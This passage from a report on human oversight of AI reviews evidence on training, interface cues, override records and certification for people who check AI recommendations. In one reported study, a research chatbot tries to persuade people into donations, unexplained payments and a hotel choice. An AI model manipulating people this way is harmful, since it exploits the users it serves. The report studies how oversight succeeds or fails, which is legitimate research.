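The trial tested only a few extra minutes of reading, so its result is weak evidence about the effects of a 20-hour course. Puppart and Aru also cite earlier experiments in which brief instruction worked better. Chiang and Yin (2021) found that a short warning about an AI's poorer performance on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. Morrill and Noetel (2023) reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance with a five-minute text on AI literacy, and Bo and colleagues (2024) did so with reminders to verify the AI's information. Unlike a general lecture on AI's fallibility, Chiang and Yin's warning has the advantage of showing people when to be careful.

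Simply telling people to distrust AI seems to help least. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had people sort images with help from an AI whose advice got worse during the experiment. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it, according to *Study published: Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, an account by TRR 318, the German research project behind the study.

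### Resisting persuasion and choosing when to ask

Two larger trials of AI instruction found clearer benefits, though neither involved checking recommendations. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a game in which the player acts as a language model in training. Players predict the next word, imitate sample answers and choose the replies that earn the highest reward. The researchers assigned 274 American adults to the game or to a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked with a chatbot that asked for a donation to a children's charity, tried to extract money for no stated purpose, or steered them towards a particular hotel.

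People who had played the game had 42% lower odds of being persuaded by the chatbot (*p* = .045), though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 66%. Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal, where refusing does not mean catching an error. So the result could again reflect a general reluctance to go along with AI.

One result may point to a more selective effect. Among people who paid, those who had played the game gave more on average to the charity than those who had not ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). But the game also affected who paid at all, so the two groups of payers may have differed in other ways.

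In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues studied 592 Australian adults without a university education. After viewing a short animation or a set of images, people were less inclined to ask ChatGPT higher-risk health questions, but no less inclined to ask lower-risk ones. An employer would want this kind of selective caution. However, the researchers measured what people intended to ask, and a person who chooses questions sensibly may still believe a wrong answer.

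### The literacy people already have

Studies can also compare people who already differ in AI literacy. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. Participants got about 13 right, three more than a comparable group without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points on average.

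People who rated their own AI literacy more highly were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. The pattern appeared again in a second study with 452 people, some of whom worked without AI. This time the researchers offered extra money for accurate self-assessment, so carelessness is less likely to explain the inaccurate judgments.

The evidence from Fernandes and colleagues doesn't show that AI literacy causes overconfidence, although Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, said in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The researchers measured literacy with SNAIL, a self-report scale, and did not teach anyone about AI. Self-ratings on a similar scale were almost unrelated to knowledge-test scores. People who generally overrate themselves will claim both high AI literacy and a high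 score on the logic problems, whatever they know about AI.

Another reason for doubt is that participants in the first study completed SNAIL after the problems. Believing they had done very well with ChatGPT may have led some of them to rate their AI skills more highly.

The experiment also didn't measure whether the self-described experts accepted more wrong answers. But its main finding matters for supervision whatever role literacy plays. A benefits officer who believes she decides 17 claims in 20 correctly, when the true number is 13, will refer too few of them to a colleague and may see no reason to recheck her decisions. Most participants in the experiment rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question, and many pasted in the problem and accepted the answer.

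Other comparisons between people suggest that AI literacy improves supervision. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation than those who were "extremely familiar". Familiarity was again self-rated, and following the AI is a mistake only when the AI is wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) reported that people with more background knowledge of AI tended to show less over-reliance and less under-reliance. In all these studies, education or occupation could explain the difference.

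Job experience may offer more protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
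|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists with different levels of experience were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were good, so an employer who checked only those cases would hardly have noticed the value of experience. Experience helped more when the suggestions were bad, though even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of those mammograms wrong. Such findings suggest that an agency should be careful about choosing a recent graduate who knows more about AI to replace an officer with twenty years' experience.

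### Practising on the errors themselves

A course can also have people practise judging AI outputs, which is closer to a supervisor's work than reading about AI outputs. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The pupils discussed common faults in AI answers. They then worked in small groups, predicting whether a prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, trying it, evaluating the result and revising the prompt if necessary.

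Two days later, 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 others solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half the prompts left out important information and so tended to produce poor answers. The researchers didn't tell the pupils this.

Pupils from the workshop used the faulty prompts less often than the other pupils (51.5% of the time against 66.7%). When they did use one, they were about twice as likely to ask a follow-up question (59.2% against 27.9%). Their judgements of whether an answer was correct also depended more on the quality of the prompt. They used good prompts almost as often as the other pupils (74.4% against 79.2%), so the workshop did not just teach them to reject every prompt.

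This result is more encouraging than Puppart and Aru's, but the evidence is weaker because the school assigned whole classes to groups by timetable, so the groups may have differed in scientific ability beforehand. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If weaker pupils were more likely to be absent, the workshop would look more effective than it was.

The gain in the final answers was also modest, from 10.3 to 11.4 points out of 20, and the pupils were not significantly better at telling good prompts from bad ones. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop may mainly have helped pupils to act on doubts they already had. Such a workshop might help someone like the officer who finds the doctor's letter and signs the refusal anyway, unless pressure of work stopped him from acting on his doubts.

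When pupils without the training replaced a good prompt with their own, their answers scored about 4 points lower than when they kept it. Trained pupils who replaced a good prompt showed no such drop. Teaching people to intervene can evidently leave them worse off if they are not also taught how to improve on what they reject.

Practice is of little use without feedback. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits, then had them diagnose a case before and after consulting a chatbot. After using it, 65 students became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They noticed that they had changed their minds but apparently did not know whether their diagnoses had improved.

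Hayden and colleagues had no group without the lecture, so they could not measure its effect. They recommend that teachers discuss the case with students afterwards. A benefits agency could do much the same with old claims. It could record an officer's decision before and after she sees the AI's recommendation, then tell her which changes were mistakes.

### Learning where one system fails

The most specific kind of training teaches people which cases a particular system tends to get wrong. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures to decide whether a pattern of failure is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of the system's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong outputs that fit the pattern divided by the number of right outputs that fit it.

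In the earlier example of 1,000 files with 100 wrong recommendations, the summary omits a medical letter from 30 of the files with wrong recommendations and 18 of those with correct ones. The pattern "omits a medical letter" therefore has a coverage of 30% and an error ratio of 30 ÷ 18, or about 1.7, which make it a good candidate. "Long files" might cover more of the errors but fit so many correct recommendations that the advice would be useless.

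Stringham and colleagues treat a ratio of 0.5, one error in every three cases, as high enough to teach. On a set of school maths problems, they found five error patterns that met this threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. For GPT-4o, a stronger model, they found only one, which covered 11.2%. Both models are now old, but the comparison suggests that as systems improve, their remaining errors may be rarer and more scattered, leaving trainers fewer simple rules to teach.

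Someone also has to discover the patterns. Stringham and colleagues already knew them from the labels on the problems, and tested whether automatic methods could find them too, with mixed results. A benefits agency might do better to ask the people who handle its appeals, at least about errors that claimants notice.

Teaching people accurate patterns may not improve their final decisions. In an earlier experiment by Mozannar and colleagues (2023), such lessons made people more accurate when they classified images with an AI's help, but not when they answered exam questions with a language model. Stringham and colleagues then tested whether people could predict when the model would fail. The teaching improved these predictions, even though it had not improved the joint accuracy of person and model.

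A person may correctly expect an AI model to fail on an equation but be unable to solve it herself. This knowledge earns no marks in an exam, but it could be valuable in a benefits office, where an officer who knows that a recommendation is probably wrong can escalate it. Trials of training that let participants only accept or override a recommendation may therefore underestimate what they have learned.

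*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, recommends that clinicians train in simulations with deliberately wrong AI recommendations, and that they form their own opinion before consulting the AI. The simulations would teach clinicians how a system fails and give them practice in catching its errors. The proposal is sensible but untested.

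### Changing what the supervisor sees

An employer can also change what the software shows staff instead of giving them more training. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 doctors who had received AI training. Each doctor evaluated six cases with optional suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and the suggestions for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the suggestions. The other also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light.

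The doctors with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups had AI training, so the cues improved scores beyond what training alone had done.

The trial doesn't show which cue helped. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) discusses an experiment with 272 participants that compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Stating the system's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing how it had performed on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. The coloured light in Qazi and colleagues' trial changed from case to case, so it may have produced most of the benefit.

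Knowing that a system is 90% accurate doesn't help the benefits officer decide which files to open. If she knows that it was wrong in 14 of the last 40 claims with a medical letter, she can focus on claims with such letters. The agency would need to have checked those 40 claims properly, since a record based only on successful appeals would make the system seem better than it is.

Participants in the experiment Wang describes made better decisions without reporting that they understood the system better. The opposite happened in Puppart and Aru's trial. Wang infers that people learn how far to trust a system by seeing how it performs rather than through explanation. The contrast between the two studies may support this inference, but their participants did very different tasks.

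The coloured lights have a weakness that probably did not show in the trial. Qazi and colleagues derived each rating from three language models of different families, so the doctors were receiving a second opinion from other AI systems. Those models were well placed to spot an error that the researchers had inserted into ChatGPT's suggestion. They might be worse at spotting an error that ChatGPT made itself, because they may make the same mistake. Mishra and colleagues found that people caught fewer errors when two verdicts from the same model agreed, and a green light on a wrong refusal could have a similar effect.

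Other changes to the interface have had mixed results. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that showing the AI's confidence led people to follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong, while visual explanations made only a slight difference. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, written reasons from the AI reduced under-reliance, but highlighting parts of the text did not. Persuasive reasons can also increase acceptance of wrong advice, so before adding them, an agency should check how often people reject correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

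One legal example is more promising. A court may grant a default judgment when the person being sued does not respond, so a reviewer has to check the creditor's papers without hearing the other side. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant that supplies citations for the reviewer to check. People using it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate in judging the requirements and spent over 25% less time on each. They made 62% fewer errors about the balance of the debt and 48% fewer about the debtor's address.

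Reviewers correctly rejected more claims in one category of serious defects (up 33 points) and correctly accepted more in one category of minor defects (up 13 points), so the improvement did not come merely from rejecting more. These figures concern faults in the creditors' papers and do not show how often reviewers caught the assistant's mistakes. Even so, the design would suit a benefits office. An officer could quickly check a summary that linked each statement to a page of the file, but would still have to look for anything it had left out.

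### Choosing between a course, practice and a better screen

A general course is the easiest of these options to buy, and officers can use what they learn with any system. It might be enough for experts who know nothing about AI. But it may make officers more suspicious of AI outputs without making them better at judging which are wrong, as Puppart and Aru's text seems to have done. An agency can reduce this risk by including many correct outputs in the exercises and telling officers how often its own system is wrong.

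Practice with feedback costs more, but it is better suited to officers who look for errors and keep missing the same kind of error. The evidence for it is still limited because Clerc and colleagues studied schoolchildren without random assignment, and Stringham and colleagues improved people's predictions rather than their final decisions.

Changing the screen has the best support in a trial with professionals and planted errors. It also helps busy officers who may have forgotten last year's course. But it works only as well as the signal on the screen. An officer who has learned to check the colour instead of the file will miss errors when the colour is wrong, so an agency that installs coloured signals has a new reason to test its staff without them.

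None of these experiments studied officials deciding benefit claims, so an agency may have to run its own trial. Suppose untrained officers miss 40% of the errors planted in AI recommendations, and the agency would consider a course worthwhile if it cut this to 30%. If every decision were independent, the trial would need about 350 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, or 18 officers per group with 20 errors each.

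In reality, one officer's decisions tend to resemble each other, because a person who skips attachments does so in file after file. If the correlation between an officer's decisions is a modest 0.1, the trial needs about 50 officers per group. An agency with 60 officers who sign decisions would have to run the trial with another agency. If each of the 100 officers reviewed 40 files, half of them correct, at ten minutes a file, the trial would take about 670 hours of officers' time in total.

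The agencies could train half their officers before the test and the rest afterwards, so that everyone takes the course. Testing officers on a second set of files six months later would show whether the first group had kept what it learned. Clerc and colleagues tested their pupils only two days after the workshop, and Puppart and Aru's students finished the whole experiment in 24 minutes on average.

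## What records of real decisions show

An agency that can't spare its officers for a trial still has a record of every recommendation they received and every decision they signed. It can quickly use these records to calculate each officer's override rate (the share of recommendations the officer rejected), but the rate is weak evidence of skill.

Suppose two officers each receive 2,000 recommendations, of which 200 are wrong. One overrides exactly those 200, while the other overrides 200 correct recommendations and accepts all the wrong ones. Both have an override rate of 10%. To tell them apart, the agency has to know which recommendations were wrong, and it may never find out unless a claimant appeals.

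Rates of agreement have the same weakness. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges who saw advice from one pretrial risk tool followed it 70% of the time. They may have been right to reject it the rest of the time, and they would probably have made many of the same decisions without it.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

At an American bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city decided between 2016 and 2020 with advice from a scoring tool. The tool is much simpler than modern AI. It adds up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions, converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, and recommends release or detention. The judges overrode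 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested for a new crime. Researchers can see whether released defendants did either of these things, but not whether detained defendants would have done so if released. The share of judges who did worse than the tool could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on what researchers assume about the detained defendants.

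Angelova and colleagues narrowed the range by using the court's rota, which in effect assigned judges to cases at random. Judges on the same shifts saw similar defendants, and some judges released almost everyone. The researchers used the differences between strict and lenient judges to estimate how many defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if the judges had released them all. They repeated the estimate for defendants below each risk score. They compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, so that lenient judges would not look worse just because they released more people.

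An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the tool would have done, and an estimated 69% did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random. The second figure is rough, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. Of the defendants they released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everybody had been released.

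Other aims the judges might have had, such as preventing violence or treating racial groups more equally, don't seem to explain the results. The results were similar when the researchers counted only arrests for violent crimes, and the judges who predicted best also tended to be fairer.

Neither a judge's override rate nor years of experience was significantly related to how well the judge did. The better judges apparently made better use of information that the tool ignored. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

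All the judges had received training on the scoring system. Without an untrained group for comparison, nobody can tell whether the training helped, but it did not ensure good overrides. The judges had the authority to override the tool for any reason. They may have been short of time, because hearings generally lasted less than five minutes and they usually decided beforehand from a written report. Most of them seem to have lacked skill at predicting how defendants would behave, which is a matter of knowing the job rather than knowing AI.

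Incentives may also have affected their decisions. A judge may hear about a defendant who commits a crime after release, but never learns that a detained defendant would have caused no trouble. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to judges by reducing their liability. A benefits officer might similarly sign a doubtful refusal because she can blame the system if the refusal turns out to be wrong, and a course on AI would not remove that temptation.

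### Screeners who saw faulty scores

Staff on a child-welfare hotline did rather better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who take calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide which to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical model that scores most cases from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child being removed from home is high enough, the model marks the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a manager's approval to close it without one.

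A software fault sometimes fed the model zeros in place of real data, so workers saw wrong scores. The county disclosed the fault, which allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues to compare the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Researchers could not ethically have planted such errors in calls about real children. The study covered 11,802 cases from before and after the model's introduction.

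Workers overrode the model in 34% of the cases it marked mandatory for investigation, and in 43% of those it had marked by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the score should have been higher, and around 30% otherwise.

Their suspicions were often justified. In that score range, investigators offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others they visited.

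The two studies can both be right, because the screeners' task was easier than the judges' in one respect. De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the model should have calculated, whether or not the child was in danger. The screeners had to notice that a score didn't fit the family's records, while the judges had to predict behaviour better than a tool that was working properly.

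The screeners were also well equipped to check the model, because they could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct, and had learned the job before the model arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who start work after a tool is introduced would do as well. Needing a manager's approval limited the screeners' authority, but they still rejected many recommendations.

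None of these advantages is knowledge about AI. A benefits officer has a similar advantage when a summary omits a doctor's letter that is still in the file. She would lose that advantage if her agency removed the attachments from her screen to speed up the work.

### Lawyers who file invented cases

Unlike the bail tool and the child-welfare model, which produce a number, language models produce text. The best-known record of professionals failing to check that text comes from the courts. Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually citations to cases that don't exist. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 such decisions as of 23 November 2026.

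Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of these cases involve people representing themselves. But many involve qualified lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries with a lawyer and 885 with a self-represented person in the October version of the database. The number with a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by 12 October.

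The quarterly total for all kinds of people has begun to fall. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. The recent figures may rise as he finds more decisions. He credits the decline largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, AI tools are giving lawyers fewer invented cases, but lawyers may be checking no more carefully than before.

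The database can't show what share of AI errors lawyers catch. It doesn't include invented cases that lawyers delete before filing, and nobody knows how many faulty filings have gone unchallenged. Fake cases are also among the easier errors to find, because anyone can look them up. Hicks warns that AI can produce arguments that subtly hurt the client, and a court has less reason to mention those.

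One of the failures happened at Sullivan & Cromwell, which requires its lawyers to complete two training modules before they can use generative AI and verifies that they have done so, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*. The modules include a warning about invented citations and the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". In April 2026 the firm told a bankruptcy judge in New York that its emergency motion contained invented or incorrect citations and misquoted authorities.

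Lack of knowledge is therefore an unlikely explanation, unless someone used an AI tool from outside the firm. Lack of authority is also unlikely, since a lawyer who can't find a case can remove it from the draft. A shortage of time is more plausible because the motion was an emergency. Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI-generated errors* reports that the firm said its protocols were not followed and its ordinary citation checks also missed the errors. Each checker may have relied on another to catch them.

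Incentives may explain why Boies Schiller Flexner, a law firm on the other side of the dispute, found the errors and brought them to Sullivan & Cromwell's attention. Earlier in the year, Boies Schiller lawyers had apologised to another court for failing to catch invented material that a partner firm had put into a joint filing. Different lawyers may have worked on the two cases, but a lawyer has a strong reason to look up every case an opponent cites and less reason to suspect a colleague's draft.

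Sullivan & Cromwell said it was considering whether to improve its training and review. Changing the review seems more promising. The firm could, for instance, require someone who did not write the draft to open every cited case. The training may still have prevented other errors that nobody recorded, so one incident doesn't show that it was useless.

Judges can miss invented cases too. In May 2026, Georgia's supreme court vacated a trial court's order in a case where, according to Charlotin, both a prosecutor and a judge had used AI. The penalties included a six-month suspension from appearing before the supreme court and 12 hours of continuing legal education.

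### Police who rely on a face match

Face-recognition software compares a photograph of a suspect with a large collection of faces and returns possible matches. Because two people can look alike, officers need other evidence before they arrest anyone.

In September 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, reported on seven law enforcement agencies that had used facial recognition software. All seven began using it without requiring training. According to GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology*, agencies with available data had made about 60,000 searches. A follow-up GAO statement reported that by April 2023 two of the seven had begun requiring training, two were still using the software without requiring it, and three had stopped using the software.

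These figures are evidence of poor management, but they do not show how many of the searches led to mistakes or whether trained staff made fewer of them. One of the recommendations in GAO (2023) was that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) regularly monitor whether its investigators had completed their training. GAO now lists this recommendation as implemented, so ICE can at least tell who has finished the course.

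In November 2026, the police inspectorate reported that some British investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". RFR, or retrospective facial recognition, means searching for a face after the event. This account comes from Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian. Training should help, because officers can learn this rule quickly. The inspectors also found that some investigators didn't always make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. Lack of knowledge could explain this too, but so could a heavy caseload.

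It is harder to say why police in Jacksonville, Florida, made wrongful arrests. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reports that they treated possible facial recognition matches as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, instead of as leads to investigate. An officer might do this because he doesn't know the difference, or because he knows it but wants to close the case. His department could first ask him to explain what a match means. If he answers correctly, the department should look at his workload and what his superiors reward.

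Courts may also examine whether a police department trained its officers adequately. Burt (2026) reports in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* that a wrongful-arrest lawsuit over a face match in Reno, Nevada, depends on training. This gives departments a good reason to keep course records, even if the courses do little to improve officers' decisions. A rule against requesting arrests without separate evidence would, if enforced, protect suspects whether the officer was ignorant, rushed or too eager.

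Facial recognition matches have contributed to over a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. Like the database of invented citations, this count includes only mistakes that came to light, so dividing it by the number of searches would not give an error rate for officers.

### Judging one person from the record

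Even if an agency eventually learned the right answer in every case, it would struggle to judge a single officer. Suppose she receives 20 wrong recommendations and overrides 12 of them, a hit rate of 60%. Her true hit rate could be higher or lower, because those 20 errors may have been unusually hard or easy to spot.

The officer caught 12 of the 20 errors, and a standard method gives a 95% interval of about 36% to 81% for her true rate. If her true rate were 36%, she would catch 12 or more only about 2.5% of the time. If it were 81%, she would catch 12 or fewer only about 2.5% of the time. (The slightly narrower range given earlier for Officer A, who also caught 12 of 20, comes from a common approximation.) On this evidence, the officer might miss nearly two-thirds of errors or fewer than one in five.

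The table shows how many decisions she would have to make for a more precise estimate, if she kept catching 60% of the errors.

| Errors caught | 95% interval | Decisions if the AI errs once in 10 | Decisions if the AI errs once in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 36%–81% | 200 | 2,000 |
| 30 of 50 | 45%–74% | 500 | 5,000 |
| 60 of 100 | 50%–70% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 240 of 400 | 55%–65% | 4,000 | 40,000 |

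An officer who decides 2,000 claims a year with a system that errs once in 100 cases will encounter 20 errors a year and need 20 years to encounter 400. The agency will have replaced the software long before then. The agency would need about 80 errors per officer, or 8,000 decisions each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between an officer who catches 60% of errors and one who catches 80%. That is four years of claims for each officer.

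These figures assume that someone independently checks every file. If the agency rechecks only 5% of the officer's decisions, it will see 100 files a year and, on average, one error. In a year with one error, her measured hit rate will be either 100% or 0%.

The same records give much better evidence about unnecessary overrides, because correct recommendations are so common. The officer receives about 1,980 of them a year. If she overrides 99, or 5%, the interval runs only from about 4% to 6%. An agency that checks every file can therefore find out fairly soon that an officer overrides too many correct recommendations, but it may need years to find out that she accepts too many incorrect ones.

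The bail study had the same difficulty on a larger scale. The judges decided about 610 cases each on average, but Angelova and colleagues say their estimates are generally too imprecise to assess individual judges reliably. The differences between judges were still real. After allowing for chance, judges' performance in the first half of the period correlated at 0.64 with their performance in the second half.

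An agency can shorten the wait by seeding errors or by pooling its officers' records. If 60 officers each meet 20 errors in a year and catch 60% overall, the agency has 1,200 errors to study and can estimate the share of errors the office catches to within about three percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if the officers differ a lot in skill.

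## Whether a certificate predicts competence in real decisions

An agency that hires a benefits officer can't wait years to learn from her record how many AI errors she catches. If she has an AI certificate, the agency may use it to predict how well she will catch them and let her sign decisions in her first week. Whether that is reasonable depends on how well passing the exam predicts performance on the job.

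### What makes a test valid

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argues that validity is a property of the meaning people give to a test score and the actions they base on it, not of the test itself. The same score on an AI vocabulary quiz may be good evidence that an officer knows the vocabulary but poor evidence that she would reject a wrong refusal.

Michael Kane, a specialist in licensing exams, turned this idea into a method. Whoever wants to use a score sets out each step from the candidate's performance to the final decision, then looks for evidence for each step. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, list the steps as scoring, generalisation, extrapolation, and interpretation or use. For an AI certificate, they correspond to four premises:

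1. The score reflects the candidate's own ability.
2. The candidate would do about as well on other tasks and with other AI systems.
3. Performance in the exam carries over to work, where errors are rare, time is short and authority is limited.
4. The pass mark separates people who are fit to supervise from people who are not.

The inference from "passed the exam" to "fit to supervise" needs all four premises. If they are independent, an employer who is 80% sure of each should be only about 41% sure that they all hold. They probably aren't fully independent, since a careful exam designer will tend to do well on several, but the employer should still be less sure of all four together than of any one. Less support is needed if a certificate is meant to show only that its holder can explain what a hallucination is, because then nobody has to show that exam performance carries over to the benefits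 office.

The most direct evidence would come from following certificate holders into their jobs and counting the AI errors they catch and the correct outputs they reject. The guides and handbooks for the OpenAI, IAPP and ISACA credentials report no such study. Peh and colleagues apply Kane's four steps to the SIAA Standard. They find support only for the scoring and for where the pass mark is set, and that support comes from simulation. For now, an employer has to judge the premises mostly on indirect evidence.

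### The candidate's own ability

A candidate who takes an exam at home can paste the questions into a chatbot, have a friend beside her to help, or memorise questions that earlier candidates have leaked. Messick calls this "construct-irrelevant easiness", meaning that something other than the ability being tested makes the test easier for some people. The AI floor has the same effect when candidates are allowed to use AI.

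Even well-established certifying bodies find this hard to prevent. According to Margolis and colleagues, some medical boards now let doctors answer questions at home, at any time of year and without a proctor. The doctors may consult reference works but not colleagues, a rule that is difficult to enforce.

Still, this is the easiest of the four premises to secure. A certifying body can check candidates' identities, watch them during the exam, replace leaked questions, and ask them to explain their answers without AI. An employer can reasonably accept the premise for a supervised exam but should doubt it for an unsupervised online badge.

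An exam score can also understate a person's competence. An officer who reads slowly may fail because the questions are wordy, even though she would have found the doctor's letter. That may be fair, since she has to read files all day. It would be less fair if she failed because she did not know the technical terms for parts of a neural network.

An exam can measure the candidate's own ability and still cover too little of the job, a fault Messick calls "construct underrepresentation". An exam with no questions on escalation has this fault even if it is closely proctored.

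### Other tasks and other AI systems

People who do one task well often do a similar one badly. In The Bar Examiner's *The Role of Licensure Tests*, Kane describes how the National Board of Medical Examiners spent three years trying to develop a reliable way to assess medical students at the bedside. When two observers each rated the same student in a different situation, their ratings agreed no more often than chance would predict. Training the observers better does not solve this, because much of the variation is in the students' performance.

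A live AI system adds more luck, and Peh and colleagues give a formula for the number of tasks an exam then needs. With one marker per task, it is

*n* ≥ [*ρ* ÷ (1 − *ρ*)] × (*T* + *A* + *M*) ÷ *P*

Here *ρ* is the reliability the examiner wants, and *P* is the variance due to real differences between candidates. *T* is the variance due to some tasks suiting some candidates better than others, *A* is the variance due to the AI's randomness, and *M* is the variance due to marking. Suppose *P* is 1, *T* is 3, *A* is 1 and *M* is 0.5. For a reliability of 0.8, the exam needs 4 × 4.5 = 18 tasks. If the examiner used recorded AI recommendations, this would remove *A* and reduce the number to 14.

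Multiple-choice exams do fairly well here because a candidate can answer 100 questions in the time it takes to work through a few claim files, but each question resembles the job less than a claim file does.

It is harder to show that a score would also predict competence with other AI systems. The skills needed also differ between jobs. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* suggests that overseeing a self-driving car may require sustained vigilance, while people who oversee hiring or credit systems may need training in moral reasoning. A single exam for all these jobs would have to leave out much of what each one requires.

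Even if the certificate holder stays in the same job, the supplier can replace the AI model. If it does so every six months, a two-year certificate will remain valid through at least three replacements, and will partly be evidence of skill with software no longer in use.

But some of what she knows remains useful with a new model, including the benefit rules and her habit of opening attachments. Peh and colleagues also distinguish tasks that exploit a particular model's typical errors from tasks structured so that simply copying the answer fails with any model. For example, a medical letter might arrive after the candidate has consulted the AI, so that she has to notice that the earlier answer is out of date. Such tasks should stay useful for longer, though a candidate who forwards every new message to the AI may still pass some of them.

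A certifying body could therefore name the system and version on the certificate and require a short retest on new faults after each update. Some medical boards already send doctors a few questions every month or two, partly to keep their knowledge current. A handful of practice files from the latest version of the benefits system would help keep officers' knowledge current in the same way.

### From the exam to the office

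At work the officer has a queue, encounters few errors and may need her manager's approval to disagree with the AI, so she will probably catch a smaller share of the errors than she did in the exam.

A certificate can overstate how well everyone will do at work and still predict who will do best. Suppose one officer catches 90% of errors in the exam and 60% at work, while another catches 70% and 40%. The exam scores overstate both officers' performance at work, but an agency that hired the officer with the higher score would still get the better one.

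The reply fails if working conditions change how officers rank. A slow, careful officer may come top in an exam with a generous time limit, then start signing unread files when the queue grows. Limited authority can also remove the differences between officers, since those who can't override recommendations may all sign the same decisions.

Evidence from other jobs gives some support to the view that certificates predict competence. Peh and colleagues report that work-sample tests are among the better predictors of job performance in hiring, although estimates of their accuracy vary. That favours exams built from realistic claim files, but few AI credentials seem to use them. The best available evidence on courses and written exams comes from other fields and is mixed.

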